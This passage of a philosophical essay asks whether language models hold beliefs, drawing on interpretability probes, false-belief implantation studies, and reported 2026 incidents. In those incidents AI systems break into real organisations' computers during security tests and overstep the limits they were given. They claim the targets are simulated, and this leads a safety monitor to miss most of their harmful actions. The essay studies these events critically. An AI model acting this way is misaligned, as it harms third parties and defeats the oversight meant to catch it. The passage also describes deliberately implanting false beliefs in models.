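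Ruth could also say that the chatbot is fairly sure the museum is open, which uses the graded version of the belief-desire model. She would then have to say where the degree of belief comes from. The network does compute probabilities, but they are probabilities of words. If it gives "open" a probability of 0.9 after "On Mondays the museum is", that is a forecast about a text, and the forecast might be the same for a sentence in a novel about an invented museum. Ruth could also go by what the chatbot writes, such as "I'm 70 per cent sure", or by whether it acts like someone who has doubts, for example by suggesting that she ring first, but these measures may disagree with the word probabilities and with each other.

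When Ruth says that the chatbot believes the museum is open, she may be making a very weak claim, that it will go on recommending the museum until she corrects it. An engineer who uses the same words may mean that some state inside the network represents the museum as open, and that this state produced the recommendation. Which claim someone needs depends on their purpose. Ruth can plan her day knowing only what the chatbot will recommend, but the engineer can't repair the network without knowing what caused the recommendation.

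In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Henry Shevlin (2026) distinguishes people who ascribe thoughts to a chatbot as they would to a character in a film from people who mean it literally. He expects that some users are unsure how seriously to take their own ascriptions. Godfrey-Smith thinks much everyday talk about people involves the same uncertainty.

### Mindless machines, role play and minimal agents

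Shevlin sorts views about AI minds into three frameworks. The first holds that AI systems are mindless machines, and that ascribing beliefs to them is both false and inappropriate. Its proponents reject such ascriptions even when they are construed weakly, often arguing that a language model only predicts words by multiplying large tables of numbers, so its behaviour can be explained without beliefs. Shevlin answers with David Marr's point that one can describe the same system by the task it performs, the steps it follows, or its physical parts. For example, describing the nerve fibres in the skin doesn't make it wrong to say that they help people avoid getting too hot. Shevlin is right that a complete account at one level doesn't rule out the others, since otherwise neuroscience might already have ruled out human beliefs. But this only answers an objection, and gives no reason to think that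 chatbots believe things.

Shevlin keeps part of the first framework. By some estimates, about 4 per cent of people have no mental images, yet they do well in tests such as mentally rotating an object. We say that these people manage without imagery, so "mental image" is what Shevlin calls a deep concept, one that depends on how the mind works. He thinks that "belief" is shallower and depends much less on inner workings. On Godfrey-Smith's account, depth depends on how we construe a word, not on the word itself. A driver uses "he wants to turn left" in a shallow way, but a court can use the same words in a deep way. Shevlin is then in effect advising us to construe talk of a chatbot's beliefs weakly, which is good advice for only some purposes.

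The second framework treats the chatbot as playing a role. Shevlin adapts it from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who recommend talking about a chatbot's beliefs as we talk about a fictional character's, without making strong claims about what the system is really like. Shevlin considers a stronger form, in which it is useful to talk about the character's beliefs but the system itself has none. On this stronger view, the folk-psychological model applies to the character but does not fit the other targets under any strong construal.

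Shevlin doubts that users can keep the fiction in mind, because companies design companion apps to make them forget it. He also asks who is playing the part. We can predict how an actor will perform a role because the actor has intentions, and if nobody stands behind the chatbot's character, its consistency needs another explanation. Perhaps the system stitches together pieces of what humans have written, as in a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing after seeing only a fragment of it. Shevlin thinks this explanation fits early systems, whose tone and personality wandered, better than current assistants, which keep one character while they search the web and use other programs. That consistency does need explaining, but its cause may be the later training on rated answers, and a stable cause need not be an actor with beliefs.

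On the third framework, which Shevlin develops himself, language models may count as minimal cognitive agents. He wants to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system has beliefs with several questions about how far its states qualify as beliefs. These degrees are different from degrees of confidence, such as the woman's 0.3 for rain. A chatbot might be good at drawing consequences from what Ruth tells it but bad at giving her the same answer tomorrow.

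### Representing a board and acting on a plan

Goldstein and Levinstein require two things of a believer: internal states that represent the world, and stable dispositions to act. Their evidence for the first includes an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists did not include the rules or mention a board, but the network learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to use only the network's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

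The network had not simply memorised games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when researchers left every game that began with one of them out of the training data, the network played those games equally well. A probe could still be picking up a correlation that plays no part in how the network chooses its moves. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a further test that addresses this. Researchers altered the activations so that the probe would read a white piece on a square instead of a black one, and the network then made moves that suited a white piece. This supports a strong construal, on which the network contains a state that represents the square and affects its moves.

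Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action, and they consider two traditions. Interpretationists, among whom they count Dennett and Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain sufficiently complex behaviour, whatever its internal states. Representationalists such as Fodor require an internal state that represents the fact in question and plays the right causal role. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, interpretationists defend a weaker construal and representationalists a strong one, and both groups present their construal as an account of what belief is.

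An interpretationist can cite AI agents that write software as evidence that AI systems have beliefs. These agents break a task into parts, write a plan, test the code and try something else when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find this hard to dismiss, but they note that users set the agent's goals, that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones (which is less true of assistants that keep notes on their users), and that several stages of training and instruction influence its behaviour in conflicting ways. They think instability may be a more serious threat, because a slight change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer.

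Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of unstable answers. Each conversation might be a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that another is writing. Alternatively, a single agent might want to please its users and tell them different things, in which case the unstable answers are lies. The first reply attributes beliefs to the agent in each conversation instead of to the model as a whole, and a belief that lasts for one conversation doesn't help predict the next. The second needs a strong construal of belief, since a liar has to believe something other than what he says, and unstable answers alone can't show that. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

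### Logging what a system thinks

Chalmers wants engineers to look for beliefs and goals inside AI systems without first deciding whether the systems have minds. He proposes a "thought logger", a program that would take full information about an AI system and list its goals and judgments as they arise. For a system playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Knowing which concepts are active would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could be parts of a plan to kill humans or of a rule against it. Similarly, a system that represents a war may believe that one has started or may be trying to start one.

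Since "belief" usually means a mental state, Chalmers introduces generalized propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind and whose contents need not fit into a sentence. A bee's map-like picture of its surroundings could qualify. He grants the Churchlands that belief and desire may be crude categories. He expects AI researchers to refine them, but thinks something like goals and models of the world will remain. Refining the categories in this way is the kind of mining Godfrey-Smith describes. The log also needs a strong construal, because its entries are supposed to track what happens inside the system.

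Chalmers thinks a thought logger will take decades, and he found serious limits in each method available when he wrote. In one well-known experiment, researchers found the part of a language model that mattered most when it placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and altered that part so that the model answered "Rome". The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. Ramsey and colleagues had argued that in a network like theirs nobody could pick out a single belief among the weights. The researchers did change one fact and some of its consequences, but what they changed was much patchier than a person's belief about where the tower is. Another method has found millions of features in one of Anthropic's language models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but a feature for the bridge does not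 by itself amount to a belief about it.

### Giving a system a false belief

Researchers can also implant a belief in a system and test how deeply the system holds it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) count an implanted fact as deeply believed to the extent that a system uses it in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does facts learned in ordinary training. They used 24 false facts, from believable news (a golfer turned down a move to a rival league) to obvious errors (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They implanted these one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods: adding a persuasive text to the prompt, editing particular parts of the network, and training the network further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presupposed the fact.

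One of the implanted false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether a system used it, the researchers asked the system to write software for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. Systems generally used the implanted facts in such tasks if they had them in their prompt or had been trained on the documents, but direct editing mostly failed to produce this behavior.

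The two methods that had worked, prompting and training on documents, gave different results when the researchers challenged the systems. They told the systems to reason from first principles, or had a second language model argue against them for four turns. Prompted systems often abandoned the fact, while document-trained ones mostly kept it and often argued back. In a separate test on six facts, giving a system more time to reason made almost no difference. Systems held the least plausible facts less firmly. A system trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as the error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Like the man who forgets birthdays, this system fits no single, simple profile.

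Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones from a network's activations, then applied them to the implanted claims. The probes tended to classify the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false under both prompting and document training, except when the claim was among the most absurd. But the prompted systems, unlike the document-trained ones, abandoned the implanted claims when challenged. So even if a probe classifies a claim as true, that is not enough to establish that the system has a belief that will guide what it does next.

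In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller network and trained new probes to detect the falsehoods, checking each probe on a topic it had not seen. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every document-trained one about events after the network's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that detecting an implanted fact does not show that the system disbelieves it. Their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might have picked up on that. A strong construal is well supported for the plausible facts, because the system's work, its replies to critics and its activations are all consistent, which they are not for gravity.

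Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single network to accept whatever fact they placed in a special tag in its prompt. They counted an answer as a success only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned where the fact came from. On simple questions about facts not seen in training, the success rate rose from 9 per cent for the original network to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The network abandoned these beliefs under pressure more often than networks trained on a single fact did. A tagged fact also lasts only as long as the tag is in the conversation, whereas training on documents about one fact changes what the network will tell anybody.

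Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" in a weak sense, to mean that the system behaves as if it believes, and they say that behaviour cannot settle whether the belief goes deeper. So they also used a "Jacobian lens", a tool that translates activity in the middle of a network into the words it points towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared far more often when the original network processed a false fact than when its prompt contained no such fact. In the trained network, they appeared about as often for false facts as for true ones. This suggests that the trained network was not marking the false facts as false while behaving as if it believed them. But Sutradhar and Roger had fitted the lens to the original network, so it could miss a mark that training had altered.

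They also rewarded the network for never naming the prompt as its source, which raised the success rate on several tests. As they acknowledge, this makes the score harder to trust, because they had trained the network on nearly what they were measuring. Pupils who lose marks for writing "the textbook says" will stop writing it, whether or not they have come to believe the textbook.

### "It believed it was in a simulation"

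The choice of construal had practical consequences in 2026, when Anthropic had to explain why its AI systems had done harm. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude systems had broken into the computers of three organisations during security tests. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic said at the time that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

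The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning while it took harmful actions against outside systems. On a predictive reading, "it believed it was in a simulation" means only that Claude acted as would an agent that had that belief and wanted to finish the exercise. We would expect such an agent to continue while the evidence was consistent with the belief, and to stop once it learned that the systems were real.

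Anthropic tested this by rerunning Claude from chosen points in the record with the evidence changed. When researchers inserted a line stating that Claude had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never went ahead by its original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This fits the simple profile. Researchers then tried strong but less explicit evidence at the point where Claude was about to commit to its plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went on acting outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. Someone relying on the simple profile would have expected the second share to fall as the first rose.

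The graded version explains the reruns better. Suppose an imagined agent assigns probability p to the company being real, values finishing the exercise at 1, and values harming a real company at −h. It should stop once p × h is more than 1. If it carries on at p = 0.5 but stops when p is close to 1, then h must lie between 1 and 2. The agent would then care only a little more about not harming strangers than about finishing a test. Anthropic did not measure p or h, but values like these fit both sets of reruns, and the fault would then lie in what the agent cares about rather than in a false belief.

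Even this profile leaves out what Anthropic calls a momentum effect. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, Claude stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if three of its own turns had followed the reminder. This effect resembles the habits that Carruthers thinks the belief-desire model handles badly in people.

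Under a causal construal, the sentence claims much more. During the run, something inside Claude represented its surroundings as simulated, and this state led it to act. Three of the incidents involved different systems, and the reruns suggest that they went wrong for different reasons:

| System | What it wrote | What researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its surroundings were simulated | Evidence that they were real | It acted outside the exercise about as often as before |
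| An internal research system | Its surroundings were simulated | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that they were real | It backed off every time, against 14 per cent with a neutral sentence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | A notice that access was not permitted | It engaged the target in 23 per cent of reruns, down from 69 |

There is good evidence that a thought about whether its surroundings were real affected what the research system did, at least when the thought was written into its reasoning. Extra evidence that the company was real changed almost nothing for Opus 4.7, so if a belief influenced its behavior, that belief was about permission. The explanation Anthropic gave in July for Mythos 5 has little support. A court faces the same questions when it asks whether a man fired a gun out of fear or hatred, but it cannot rerun the shooting with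 the fear removed.

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5 with a tool that describes a network's activations in ordinary sentences. In 44 of the 234 cases (19 per cent) where Claude's reasoning called its environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic calls the result only weakly suggestive.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident itself, Claude clearly said so in its reasoning about only 1 per cent. The 79 per cent shows what the trained network can recognise, but it does not establish that Claude knew the systems were real during that one long run.

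Anthropic takes the gap as a sign of biased reasoning, in which a system interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Some of the gap may be innocent, since the copies saw the evidence without the earlier context, including the instruction that there was no internet access. A guard who has been told that today's alarm is a drill can reasonably ignore a siren that would worry a passer-by, but he should reconsider if he smells smoke. Claude, by contrast, treated even the reactions of outside security systems as part of the exercise.

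Anthropic also judged that Claude had been reckless, by which it means willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. This describes a disposition, so a predictive construal is enough, and the judgment doesn't require knowing what Claude believed. The reruns measured the disposition fairly directly.

In criminal law, a reckless person is usually someone who is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway, so calling an agent reckless in this sense requires a claim about what was in its mind at the time. Anthropic has some evidence about what Claude had in mind. When researchers paused the record soon after Claude had committed to its plan and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure was near 15 per cent not long afterwards and later fell almost to zero. Anthropic interprets the early answers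 as a sign that Claude knowingly took actions that might do harm. But nobody asked Claude this during the actual run, and the question may have produced the thought. The answers also depended on who Claude was told would see them. It admitted possible harm 13 per cent of the time when asked in the ordinary way, and 27 per cent when told that its reply was a private note.

Anthropic's weaker charge of negligence is easier to support. Claude never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, even though its plan included steps that did not belong in an exercise. Calling this negligent requires a standard of care but no view about what Claude believed.

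### Does this make belief too cheap?

If a weak construal is enough to say that an AI system believes something, it seems to be enough to say the same of almost anything. A thermostat behaves as if it believed the room is at 60 degrees and wanted it to be at 70. Chalmers accepts that thermostats plausibly have goals and representations in his generalized sense. A critic can object that a kind of belief even thermostats have is not worth arguing about.

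Even weak ascriptions can be false. In 2025, Anthropic let a copy of Claude run a small vending business in its office, and the system announced that it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Shevlin uses the case to show why we should not take a system's descriptions of itself at face value. "It intends to deliver the goods in person" is false here even as a prediction, since nothing the system could do would count as delivering them in person.

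Belief ascriptions also differ in how much they help with prediction. Somebody who knows that a thermostat switches the heating on below 70 degrees learns nothing more by hearing what it believes. An agent that writes software follows no such short rule. To predict what it will do when a test fails, a programmer has to consider what it has read about the code and what she asked it to achieve. Dennett's point about patterns applies here, since the belief-desire description of the agent is far shorter than any other that predicts as well, whereas the thermostat's is no shorter than the rule about temperature.

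The critic is right that the word "believes" does not show how the speaker construes it. Readers of the July report would naturally have taken it as an explanation of what Claude did, and perhaps as an excuse. A predictive construal supports neither reading, because it allows us to expect that Claude will keep describing its surroundings as simulated, but not to conclude that a belief that they were simulated caused its actions.

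Showing that an AI system tends to say something also doesn't show whether it is honest. Anthropic used another language model to monitor Claude's actions in the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read Claude's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when researchers had removed the reasoning. Claude's statements that everything was simulated had apparently persuaded the monitor that nobody was being harmed. The monitor treated those statements as reports of fact, although all anyone had established was that Claude tended to produce them. The statements alone wouldn't show that Claude was lying either, because lying requires a belief that differs from the words. Anthropic found no evidence that Claude was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

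Responsibility requires still more. Even if researchers found a state inside Claude that represented the risk and did nothing to stop it, they would not have shown that Claude can answer for what it did. McGeer's account of people suggests that the missing element is the effect that having to explain oneself has on what one does. Sam, for example, stays out of the guitar shop partly because he will have to explain himself to Ruth. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised it to enter a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had no permission, which is how a person might begin to answer for himself. But they were questioning it at points in a stored record, and its admissions did not change its weights. Anthropic can change the weights by further training, as a manufacturer can adjust a mousetrap. The people who left the tests connected to the internet can answer for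 that as Sam answers to Ruth, whatever anyone concludes about Claude's beliefs.
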